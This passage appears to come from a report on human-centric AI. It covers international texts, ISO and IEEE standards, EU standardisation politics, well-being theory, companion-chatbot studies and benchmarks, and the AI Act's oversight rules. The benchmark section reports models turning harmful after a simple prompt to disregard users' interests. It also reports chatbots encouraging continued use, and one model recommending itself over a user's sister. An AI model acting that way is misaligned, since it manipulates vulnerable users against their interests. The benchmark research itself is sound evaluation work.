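Suppose a city has 500 empty flats and 10,000 applicants. Housing officers used to interview everyone, which took so long that flats stood empty for months. Now a program ranks the applicants by how much a new home would help them, using records of income, health and overcrowding. The city fills the flats within weeks, more sick children get out of damp rooms, and total welfare goes up on any sensible measure. But applicants can't speak to anyone before or after the ranking. One of them cares for a disabled brother, which the city's records don't show, and is ranked 640th, too low to get a flat.

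UNESCO's text gives this applicant the best argument. Under it, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and have the "option of making submissions to a designated staff member" who can review and correct it. The city offers nothing like this. The applicant could also invoke "final human determination", arguing that the decision is hard to reverse once another family has moved in. The city would answer that the applicant is still on the list for the next flat, and it might be right. Another objection is that the city alone chose what counts as a better life, which UNESCO leaves to individuals and groups.

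The OECD's principles help the applicant a little less. Under them, the applicant should get information that makes it possible to challenge the program's output, and the city has provided no way to challenge it. The city has a decent defence on oversight, because a manager who checks the rankings every month and can switch the program off may be enough in "the context".

In South Korea the program would probably count as high-impact AI, because it helps a local government decide who gets a public service. The supplier would have to plan for explanations and human supervision. Whether the city has the same duties is less certain, given Jang's complaint about organisations that use AI themselves. The supervisor would oversee the system, and none of the listed duties require that person to listen to the applicant. Yang points to another source of rights, an article on automated decisions in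 the Korean data protection law. But that article excludes automated decisions that public authorities make under general administrative law, so it may not apply to this program.

Japan's texts would require little of the city. The 2019 warning about excessive efficiency is about controlling people's behaviour, which ranking applicants doesn't do. The 2025 Act treats more efficient administration as a benefit of AI. Under the guideline, a human must decide the scope and conditions of AI use, which the city did when it bought the program. The guideline also says the national government should keep the basis for its decisions as clear as possible, but local governments need only respond as necessary, according to local circumstances. The applicant might therefore get an explanation, but not a chance to discuss it with someone.

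China's Initiative comes closest to fully supporting the city, because its goal is well-being and the program increases well-being. An objection would need evidence that the program discriminates or that no person could control it. China's personal information law helps the applicant more than the people-centred formula does, because it gives individuals the right to refuse a purely automated decision.

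None of these texts gives the applicant a right to a personal hearing before the decision. General administrative law may well provide one, as it does for many official decisions in many countries, but that right does not come from the idea of human-centric AI. The applicant's useful arguments come from narrow provisions about reasons, corrections and challenges, while the broad language about well-being mostly helps the city.

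### What the shared phrase is worth

Many governments have endorsed human-centric AI, and there is some evidence that this agreement could be a foundation for cooperation. In June 2019, G20 leaders, including China's, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's. By May 2023, governments had reported over 1,000 policy initiatives in more than 70 jurisdictions that follow the OECD's principles, according to the OECD's *AI principles* page. That count is better evidence of activity than of the OECD's influence, because the OECD's database also lists Japan's Social Principles, which are two months older than the OECD's own.

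Better evidence comes from the statutes. South Korea's definition of an AI system, with its "predictions, recommendations, and decisions" affecting real and virtual environments, closely follows the OECD's 2019 wording. Taiwan's follows the revised 2023 wording, including goals that are "explicit or implicit". The OECD also lists the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN as users of its definition. A company that sells software in several of these places can therefore work with one idea of what an AI system is. But the legislators copied a definition of the technology, and they had no comparable definition of "human-centric" to copy.

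The other reading is that everyone can agree on the phrase because it doesn't commit them to anything. Beijing and Taipei both use *yi ren wei ben* in their AI texts, though they disagree about democracy. Japan could leave the term out of its statute and put it back in a voluntary guideline without changing any company's legal duties. Prabhakar and colleagues make the general point that voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a statute and still carry no penalty for ignoring it.

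This reading fits the law better, but governments act as if signing such texts has consequences. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 AI summit in Paris, which was about inclusive and sustainable AI "for people and the planet" and was also not binding. They evidently thought that signing would have some disadvantage, if only that the declaration could be quoted against them in a later argument.

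## What do technical standards mean by human-centred?

Engineers used "human-centred" to describe a way of designing things long before governments applied the term to AI. Before the Second World War, people mostly adapted to machines through skill and training. Designers then began to fit machines to people, according to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026). The idea reached computing in the 1980s, when personal computers were spreading but designers still had experts in mind.

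Human-centred design now has an international standard, ISO 9241-210. Unlike most laws and declarations on human-centric AI, it contains a definition that a company can test a product against.

### A design method with four activities

ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction — Part 210* (2019) defines human-centred design as an approach that "aims to make interactive systems more usable" by focusing on how people use them and applying research on ergonomics and usability. A system is usable to the extent that particular users in a particular setting can achieve particular goals with it effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve those goals, and efficiency is how much time, effort and money they use relative to the results. ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and left it unchanged.

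The method has four activities. In step 4 of the loan application, where an employee signs each of the 7,000 decisions that a model has recommended, they might go like this:

1. Understand the context of use. The designers watch the lender's employees and learn how long they have for each file and what interrupts them.
2. Specify the user requirements. For example, an employee must be able to see the recommendation and the main figures on one screen.
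3. Produce a design, first as sketches and then as a working prototype.
4. Evaluate it with users. Employees work through realistic files while the designers note where they hesitate or make mistakes.

The team then goes back to whichever activity needs more work and repeats the cycle until the design meets the requirements. ISO calls for this repetition because many needs emerge only during development, as people react to possible solutions.

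Because a project team can do all this and then disband, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction — Part 220* (2019) describes how a whole organisation can keep the method going. Senior managers make it part of the business strategy, and the organisation provides staff and money for it across projects. Each project carries out the activities above, and somebody remains responsible for quality after launch, through upgrades and until the system is retired. The goal is "human-centred quality", which combines usability, accessibility, user experience and avoidance of harm from use.

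### A good tool for the staff and a bad one for applicants

Suppose the lender redesigns its screen in this way. Employees now spend four minutes on each application instead of twelve, make fewer typing mistakes, and like the new screen. The screen is now more usable on every part of ISO's definition.

However, the model behind the screen treats irregular income as a warning sign, so it recommends rejecting most self-employed applicants, including many who would have repaid. The old screen opened with the applicant's bank statements, but employees found them distracting, so the new one puts them three clicks away. Hardly anyone looks at them now, and employees sign unjustified rejections three times as fast as before.

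The usability test would not reveal this problem, because it measures whether employees can get through the files, which is how the lender defined their task. The 3,000 applicants whom the software rejected in step 2 never appear on this screen.

ISO chose "human-centred" over "user-centred" to emphasise effects on people other than users, such as these applicants, although it admits that the two terms are often synonyms in practice. It recommends that designers identify everyone a system can affect, directly or indirectly. In Part 220, ISO also counts financial damage to the user or "any other stakeholder" as harm from use. That seems to cover a reliable borrower whom the lender wrongly turns down.

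Most of the method is still about users, who take part in the design, give the feedback that drives revisions, and judge the result. The French title of both parts makes this focus clearer than the English one by translating "human-centred" as *centrée sur l'opérateur humain* (centred on the human operator).

The applicant is arguably a user too, because ISO includes people who make use of a system's output, and an applicant who fills in an online form uses the form. The lender should therefore test the form on applicants. But Part 220 covers the interactive systems that deliver a service, not the design of the service itself, so the lender can make its form clear without changing the credit policy it uses to reject applicants.

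Designing for users and designing for affected persons require different evidence. A team can judge how well a system serves its users by watching people work with a prototype. To judge how it treats affected persons, who may never see the system, the team needs evidence such as how often the model rejects them, how many of those rejections are mistakes and what happens to them afterwards.

### What the AI standards look at

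ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, begins with the organisation. A company that adopts it sets objectives for its AI, assigns responsibilities, deals with risks and keeps improving its procedures.

ISO and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO's general definition, which Part 220 reprints, is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and in a management system the objectives are the organisation's own. Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A new credit model might save a lender €2 million a year in bad debts but wrongly reject 400 reliable applicants, most of them from one ethnic group. Measured against the lender's financial objectives, the model's effect is mostly positive. Under the Act, the likely discrimination against the 400 is the risk, however much the lender saves. The lender could make fairness one of its objectives, but that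 would be its own choice.

These different ideas of risk are one reason the European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality management rules. The Commission gave this explanation in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In 2024, the European committee for AI standards, JTC 21, had already declined to develop two important standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The committee cited "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

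The European replacement, a draft standard on quality management, failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to consider the consequences of their AI for individuals and society. A companion standard from May 2025, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, explains how. It has separate headings for "directly affected interested parties", benefits and harms, failures and foreseeable misuse, and what the organisation will do about them. It recommends repeating the assessment throughout the system's life.

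Under ISO/IEC 42005, the lender would name self-employed people as an affected group, record that the model rejects them more often, and document its response. But the standard contains guidance and no requirements, so the lender could describe the harm accurately, approve its own assessment and still launch the model.

IEEE 7000, a standard from a professional association of engineers, covers how a product is designed. The design team works out which ethical values the system affects and turns them into requirements that an auditor can trace back to those values. For example, loan applicants might tell the team that they want the lender to judge them on their own circumstances. The team could then require that the software not complete the rejection of a self-employed applicant until an employee has opened the bank statements. A tester can check in a minute that the software enforces this,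 but can't check whether the employee read the statements.

Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, examined eight IEEE documents for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They singled out IEEE 7000 as more prescriptive and more product-focused than the other international standards they had reviewed, including those from ISO and the IEC. The product focus matters because the AI Act is largely a law about products, and a certificate of good management is little evidence of whether a particular credit model rejects the wrong people. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards also specifies that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

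Soler Garrido and colleagues also found that IEEE 7000 covers the early stages of design much better than deployment and operation, and that it would need concrete technical guidance and adaptation to the risks and European values in the Act. The standard also can't remove conflicts between values. For example, another applicant might care most about getting an answer the same day, but the rule about bank statements slows everyone down.

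ISO 9241-210, ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42005 and IEEE 7000 all describe procedures. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026), which draws on an analysis of over 500 AI standards, contrasts such standards with ones that set a result to achieve. An auditor can verify fairly easily that a company followed a procedure, but the company may have followed it only as a formality. A standard could instead set a maximum rate of wrongful rejections, though somebody would have to choose the number. Schiff warns that companies may game such targets and that auditors may struggle to check them.

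### Should standards bodies decide questions of rights?

Choosing that number is a political decision. For example, someone has to decide whether a credit model may wrongly reject 6% of reliable men and 9% of reliable women. Legislators have little time and expertise for such questions, so they pass many of them to standards bodies. Schiff describes this as a shift of responsibility from publicly accountable legislators to "relatively opaque (and sometimes captured) technical bodies".

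EU lawmakers have relied on standards for product safety since the 1980s. Ho-Dac (2023) explains in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that using standards to protect fundamental rights, as well as health and safety, was new. Some people involved think standards should leave fundamental rights to the EU's political and constitutional institutions. They can point out that private organisations write standards without a democratic debate and that the Official Journal does not print their full text, even though the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. Mantelero's objection that standards bodies lack expertise in fundamental rights supports the same conclusion.

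Ho-Dac accepts some criticisms of the process but thinks standards should deal with rights. The main dangers of some AI systems are violations of rights, so a standard that ignored rights would leave out much of the danger it was meant to reduce. Developers can also learn from standards what rights mean for their work, while legislators remain responsible for protecting those rights. Ho-Dac is a volunteer member of France's AI standards committee, and so has inside knowledge and some stake in the answer.

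This defence works best if standards can take account of rights without balancing them against other interests. A standard might require providers to measure the gap between men and women, look for its causes and publish the result, without setting how large a gap is acceptable. If the standard set a limit of three percentage points, the committee would have done the balancing, and authorities would presume that a provider below the limit met the corresponding requirement of the Act.

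The distinction may be hard to maintain. The draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, covers risks to fundamental rights, and ETUC reports that it includes methods for determining whether a provider has reached "an acceptable level of risk". If the final text specifies what is acceptable, the committee will have weighed the rights; otherwise, each provider will weigh them for its own product.

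It therefore matters who sits on the committee. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for. The European Commission largely confirmed the second point. Its own officials could see only which national standards body had appointed each expert.

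The Commission answered the first point with a spring 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence. Only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered, and ETUC notes that they may not be representative. The "independents" may also include consultants with corporate clients, whose interests the campaigners wanted disclosed. The survey's count of experts also doesn't measure who has the time to write the drafts.

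Trade unions and consumer groups also take part in the process. The trade union confederation ETUC leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the risk management standard. The EU pays ETUC about €366,000 a year and the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million for standards work of all kinds, which the Commission says covers most of their costs.

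These organisations have more trouble at national level. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and according to the European Commission, each first agrees a single position in a national "mirror committee". A union that is well represented in Brussels therefore also needs people in many national committees. When the Commission surveyed governments for its *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), 8 of the 14 that answered had no contact point for small firms, unions, consumers or academics who wanted to take part.

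The Commission responded to the complaint by saying that the work requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the results. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and national governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and described the Commission's review of finished standards as meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. This finding concerns the Commission's supervision and does not resolve the objection about democratic debate. The law on openness is also unsettled. The Court of Justice has ruled that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards, but it has not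 ruled on access to minutes or lists of participants, as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out.

### The case for usability research

Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024) argue in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* that the AI Act's success depends on the field that grew out of human-centred design. They say that no AI regulation can be reliable without a sound theory of how people interact with AI.

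The standards start from the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. People who oversee those systems must be able to understand them, stay aware of possible biases and interpret their output correctly. These requirements concern the overseer's understanding and awareness as much as the software. Inspecting a credit model's code, for example, would not show whether an employee knows what a score of 0.62 means, so someone has to test employees.

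The law gives little guidance on how to do this. For example, Calero Valdez and colleagues complain that it requires information about a system's accuracy without specifying how detailed that information must be. Existing measures may not help either. One common questionnaire about AI explanations asks people how satisfied they are, which mainly rates the system. The researchers would instead measure how well people perceive, understand and can predict what the system does with information. They expect that without better methods, companies will improvise, as many did under the EU's data protection law.

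The researchers are right that an employee's understanding should be tested with employees, and standards on human oversight, such as the draft ISO/IEC 42105, could draw on methods from human-AI interaction research. Their larger claim goes too far, because authorities can enforce rules on record-keeping or banned uses without any theory of human-AI interaction. The researchers' own field would also benefit from the extra demand for its work.

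Their argument is mostly about the person using the system, but the same methods would also work for some of the problems faced by people the system affects. The lender could show its rejection letter to people it had turned down and ask them why they didn't get the loan and which facts they could correct. If most of them couldn't answer, the letter would need rewriting. The test would not show whether the lender should have rejected them.

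## What does it mean for AI to aim at human well-being?

Recital 6 of the AI Act, which is non-binding and reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, makes greater well-being the "ultimate aim" of AI. This is a larger goal than usability, because a usability test can show whether people understand a rejection letter, but not whether AI is making their lives better. The recital also calls AI a tool, and tools have no aims of their own, so it isn't clear whose aim this is.

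Human well-being could be the system's objective, meaning what its developers train or program it to achieve. That would be strange for most systems. A bank wants its fraud detector to find fraud, and the detector would probably do this worse if it also had to weigh cardholders' happiness. The idea makes more sense for chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's reactions and have to choose which reactions count. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers a system that does what is best for a person "objectively speaking", whatever that person prefers. Such a chatbot would not help its user with self-harm, even if the user wanted it to.

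The aim could also be the provider's. A company may want to help lonely people or to sell subscriptions, and usually it wants both. The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider describes in its instructions and sales material (such as "conversation for adults"), regardless of the provider's motives.

Alternatively, the aim belongs to the law, and legislators hope that AI as a whole will leave people better off. This reading fits the wording best, because "ultimate" suggests a distant result and the recital opens with how AI "and its regulatory framework" should develop. But on this reading no single product has to raise anyone's well-being. Checking the aim would require national statistics, in which the effect of AI would be very hard to separate from the effects of wages, wars and pandemics. Most attempts at measurement therefore look at one product, where it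 is possible to compare people before and after they use it.

### Four accounts of a good life

In philosophy, well-being is what is ultimately good *for* a person, which may differ from what is morally good or good for others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three kinds, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes the standard version, from Derek Parfit. On the first kind of theory, what is best for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. On the second, it is whatever would best fulfil their desires over their whole life. On the third, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The economist Amartya Sen's capability approach adds a fourth account.

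The four disagree most about products that people both enjoy and depend on. Imagine a widower who talks to a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend, for two hours every evening. He enjoys it and would be upset to lose it. He has also stopped going to his weekly card game.

For a hedonist, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The pleasure the widower gets from the two hours counts in the chatbot's favour, minus the fun he used to have at cards and his distress whenever the service is down. Researchers could check this by asking him to rate his mood several times a day. The best-known counterexample to hedonism is the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. Many people say they would refuse to plug in because they want friends, not just the feeling of having them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025)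 treats this as an argument for either desire theories or objective lists. A companion chatbot is a little like the machine, since the widower feels understood although most people would say that nobody is understanding him.

On a desire theory, he is better off if he gets what he wants. He wants to talk to the chatbot and he can, so at first he seems better off. But he may also want to keep his friends, and the two desires now conflict. Some desire theorists count only "ideal" preferences, roughly those he would have if he were well informed and thinking clearly. Testing for these would mean asking him, away from the screen, whether he is glad about how he spends his evenings.

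An objective list might contain the five items that the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The widower has probably gained some positive emotion and lost several relationships, so he is likely to be worse off by this standard even if he is content. The weakness of such lists is that something could count as good for him while leaving him "utterly cold and uninterested", in the words of *AI Wellbeing*.

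*The Capability Approach*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines capabilities as what people can do and be if they so choose. On this account, he has lost nothing if he could still take a bus to the card game but prefers the chatbot. If he has become so dependent on the chatbot that he can't stop using it, he has lost a real freedom. The chatbot may also give a new freedom to a housebound user who has nobody else to talk to at three in the morning.

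### What experiments on companion chatbots found

The disagreement also shows up in data. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of one chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

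At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Just under a quarter of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The warm versions made no detectable difference to scores on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being.

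A hedonist would therefore see a small improvement in mood that wore off. A crude desire theorist, who counts every satisfied want, would see a product that people wanted more and more. Anyone who relied on the questionnaires would conclude that the product had no effect. The trial lasted only a month and used a cross-section of the population, so it can't rule out larger effects on very lonely people.

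Observational studies follow people for longer but are harder to interpret. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. But the link is weak, and the figures for chatbot use and for time with people come from the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they lacked company. *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (2026) raises the same possibility. In that survey, the group that used AI for emotional companionship had the least favourable real-life support and well-being.

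Results also depend on the choice of questionnaire. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) found that among 467 users, deeper companionship with AI correlated strongly with feeling that the need for connection was satisfied, but only weakly with loneliness. A company could report only the first measure and advertise its product as a great success.

### IEEE 7010, step by step

In 2020 the IEEE, the engineers' association behind IEEE 7000, published IEEE 7010-2020, a procedure for making such choices openly. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped write the standard, describe it in their paper *IEEE 7010* as the first international standard on AI's effects on well-being. The standard defines well-being as physical, mental and social flourishing that can last, with economic needs met and "a thriving ecological environment". The definition covers communities and populations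 as well as individuals.

The standard divides well-being into twelve domains: affect (feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. A hedonist, who equates well-being with pleasure, would care most about affect. Much of the remaining list reads like an objective list theory, which holds that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. The standard thus avoids committing to one theory, but a company effectively chooses one when it decides what to measure.

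It does so in a cycle of five activities, here applied to the companion chatbot with invented details:

1. **Analysis and stakeholder engagement.** The company writes down what the chatbot does, what need it meets, who uses it (including people it wasn't meant for), whom else it may affect, and what good or harm is likely. It then interviews users and others, such as their partners and adult children.
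2. **Choice of indicators.** It picks measures from established surveys, perhaps life satisfaction, a loneliness scale and weekly hours spent with friends. For each it records the source, the reason for choosing it, the domain, and any change to the wording.
3. **Data collection.** It surveys people before they start using the chatbot and at intervals afterwards, along with similar people who don't use it.
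4. **Analysis and improvement.** Suppose loneliness falls slightly but time with friends drops from six hours a week to four. The company might then have the chatbot end conversations earlier and ask about the card game.
5. **Iteration.** It repeats the assessment, with better indicators if the old ones missed something.

Under IEEE 7010, stakeholders include anyone the system affects or might affect. A lender that followed the standard would therefore have to consider rejected applicants as well as its staff, which is an advantage over a usability test.

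The procedure also has weaknesses. People who use a companion chatbot may differ from those who don't in ways that no survey captures. Schiff and colleagues admit that it is hard to attribute a change to one product, but they see this as a reason to improve the assessments rather than abandon them. The procedure sets no minimum result, and the company decides what to do about a bad one. The data is also sensitive. To find out whether its chatbot makes people lonelier, a company has to learn which of its customers are lonely, and its sales department might want to use that information.

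IEEE 7010 is voluntary, and the IEEE classes it as a "recommended practice", which is stronger than a guide but weaker than a full standard. No case studies of its use existed when it appeared, so Schiff and colleagues illustrated it with hypothetical ones.

### How the OECD measures well-being

The OECD has measured national well-being since 2011. Its framework has 11 dimensions, including income, housing, health, safety, social connections and people's own view of their lives. It also tracks four types of capital that future well-being depends on: economic, natural, human and social. The OECD's *How's Life? 2024* (2024) applies the framework using over 80 indicators.

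The OECD's approach overlaps heavily with IEEE 7010 but pays closer attention to how well-being is distributed. National averages can hide big differences, so the OECD compares groups such as men and women, compares the top of the scale with the bottom, and counts how many people fall below a minimum level.

The OECD (2025) divides people's own view of their lives into life evaluation, feelings, and eudaimonia, which is roughly a sense of meaning and purpose. Surveys usually measure life evaluation by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. The average answer in OECD countries in 2023 was 7.3. Close to 90% of member states collect such data, according to the OECD, so a company that asks the same question can compare its users' answers with national figures. However, it can't use those figures to determine how its own product affected them.

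### Scoring chatbots on their users' well-being

Benchmarks test the chatbot directly instead of relying on a survey. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced one with 1,229 questions covering seven dimensions of a good life, including character and close relationships. Language models acting as experts grade each answer on every dimension that seems relevant, so financial advice can lose points for its effect on someone's character. Each test is a single exchange, so the benchmark can't measure dependence, which takes longer to develop.

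HumaneBench, from the organisation Building Humane Technology, followed in November 2025. It tests models on 800 situations, such as a teenager worrying about body image, according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*. ForkLog reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67% of them turned harmful after a simple prompt to disregard people's interests. This bears on who is aiming at well-being, because a company that builds a companion app on somebody else's model can write its own standing instructions, and one bad instruction made many of these models harmful.

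Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran a much larger test. They collected 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks. Of these, 460 describe something a chatbot should do, such as encouraging users to see other people, and 349 describe something it should avoid, such as encouraging excessive use. They tested each criterion in three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. A language model played the user for up to six turns and often pushed the chatbot to fail. Testing ten chatbots this way produced 48,540 conversations.

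The chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. They differed much more on avoiding harm:

| Model | Did the helpful thing | Avoided the harmful thing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (highest) | 75.1% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (lowest) | 59.2% | 29.8% |

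Some results are directly relevant to the widower. The chatbots avoided inviting the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated user complained about an unhelpful sister, and Gemini 3.7 Flash eventually recommended itself as a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

The tests put chatbots under pressure, so a failure rate of 47% doesn't mean that 47% of ordinary chats go wrong. The model that graded the conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested and came second. When several outside experts reviewed a sample, the majority agreed with its verdicts 83.3% of the time, which is decent, but experts found the example conversations adequate in only 20 of 33 assessments.

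Above all, ImpactBench measures how chatbots behave, not what happens to people afterwards, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.6 Terra's users lead better lives than DeepSeek's. Tests of this kind also leave out people who never talk to the system, such as applicants scored by a credit model.

### A thousand users and a rising average

Suppose the companion company asks 1,000 users the 0-to-10 life satisfaction question before they start using its chatbot and again six months later, and a good comparison group shows that the chatbot caused the changes. Life satisfaction rises by an average of 0.21 points among 950 users and falls by 2 points for each of the other 50.

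The gains add up to 199.5 points and the losses to 100. The average therefore rises by 99.5 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.1 points. If the users started at the OECD average of 7.3, their average is now 7.4.

The chatbot met the aim if "increasing human well-being" means increasing the total. But that result depends on treating every point alike. Anyone who thinks losing a point is twice as bad as gaining one is good would call the chatbot a slight failure, because the gains add up to 199.5 points and the losses, counted double, to 200. The averages also hide how the changes were spread. People answer the question in whole numbers, so a mean gain of 0.21 could consist of about 200 people who went up one point and 750 who reported no change, while the other 50 fell from an average of 7.3 to 5.3.

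The OECD's methods would at least make the 50 visible. The company could report how many users fell below 6, or compare people who live alone with people who don't. It would still have to decide how many people it is acceptable to leave worse off, and Recital 6 gives no guidance on that.

A rights-based rule depends on whether the company wronged any of the 50, regardless of how much the other 950 gained. For example, Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI that distorts people's behaviour by manipulating them, or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. If the 50 got worse because the chatbot made them feel guilty about logging off, the company may have broken the law even though its average rose. If they lost the same two points only because the chatbot disappointed them, it probably hasn't.

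The rule also has a gap, because it would permit a chatbot that manipulated nobody but left all 1,000 users slightly less satisfied with their lives.

### Should well-being be the aim at all?

Before AI can aim at a good life, someone has to decide what a good life is, and many people would not want a software company to decide. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises this problem for objective lists of what makes a life good, asking who should write the list and whether anyone may override a person's own preferences. One answer is to let people judge their own lives, as UNESCO's recommendation does. But by that standard, if a widower says he is fine, AI has nothing to improve, whether or not he really is fine.

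A better answer is to ask the user later. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for well-being, suggests using established questionnaires in voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, and testing whether repeated use increases regret. People still judge their own lives, but they do so after the pleasant conversation is over. Some paternalism remains because the company picks the questions, but it is mild.

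Measures also tend to become less reliable once companies have a reason to raise their scores. A company that must report life satisfaction can survey users just after a cheerful chat, or leave out everyone who quit using its chatbot. Kirk and colleagues warn of a similar problem in training, where developers rely on ratings from single conversations, in which warm chatbots look best. Using several indicators, delaying the survey and having outsiders run it would all make cheating harder. Benchmarks are easier to game because their criteria are public. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers feed failures back into training. This may well produce better chatbots, but the same scores would then be weaker evidence of improvement.

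No article of the AI Act requires anyone to raise well-being, and it is hard to see how such a duty could work, since it would outlaw even a spreadsheet that left its users no happier. Laws more often forbid harm than require benefit, but people can promote well-being by other means. Schiff and colleagues suggest, for example, that governments consider IEEE 7010 when they award grants. A city buying a companion chatbot for its care homes could also write a well-being assessment into the contract, which would bind the supplier.

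### Is oversight part of well-being?

Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, treat human oversight as an ability that people can develop. It is part of a broader capacity they call "well-being efficacy", which means keeping one's agency, coherence and ethical clarity when circumstances are complex and changing. This capacity includes reflecting on one's own thinking, checking information critically, seeing long-term consequences and sharing responsibility.

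Xie and Cullen observe that laws call for human oversight as if people already knew how to do it. Official examples feature professionals, such as a doctor who approves a diagnosis, but most people meet AI in social media feeds and recommendations, where no one supervises each output. Xie and Cullen conclude that the ability to oversee AI has to spread through society. They want schools, professional training and adult education to teach it, and expect this to last longer and cost less than constantly rewriting the rules.

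They are right that oversight takes skill, and the capability approach gives some support to the rest of their argument. Being able to decide when to rely on a machine is plausibly one of the freedoms that make a life go well. The widower would benefit from noticing how he now spends his evenings.

But the proposal uses "oversight" so broadly that the word no longer means monitoring a system and having the power to intervene. A loan applicant could be very discerning and still be unable to stop the lender's software. Companies might also welcome the idea because it lets them blame harmed users for lacking well-being efficacy.

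Xie and Cullen also present their theory without data, say that tools for measuring the capacity are still in development, and note that the theory draws mainly on Western ideas about autonomy. They give no figures for their claim about cost. Part of it would be easy to test. A lender could give half of its employees the training, plant some errors in the model's recommendations, and count how many each half catches.

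## What does the EU AI Act require of human oversight?

The AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and it requires deployers to appoint suitable people to do so. It requires someone to review individual decisions before they take effect only for certain biometric systems. The main rules are in the five paragraphs of Article 14. The July 2026 amendments do not seem to have changed them, since the European Commission's *Article 14* page marks amended passages and marks none there.

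### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use", so testing a credit model thoroughly before selling it is not enough. The duty also covers the user interface, because the paragraph mentions "human-machine interface tools". If the model's warnings went to a log file that nobody at the lender could open, the provider would probably be in breach.

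Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The risks include those from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee, such as a lender using a model built for salaried customers to assess self-employed ones. Well-being is not among the listed concerns, so if an overseer notices that many borrowers regret their loans, Article 14 does not require anyone to prevent this unless it also harms the borrowers' health, safety or fundamental rights.

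Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must identify these measures, which can be of two kinds. It can build a measure into the product, such as a check that blocks a loan rejection until an employee has opened the file. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a monthly review of 5% of loan rejections. Either kind may be enough on its own.

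Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the employee who signs the model's recommendations in step 4 of the loan application, they might mean this:

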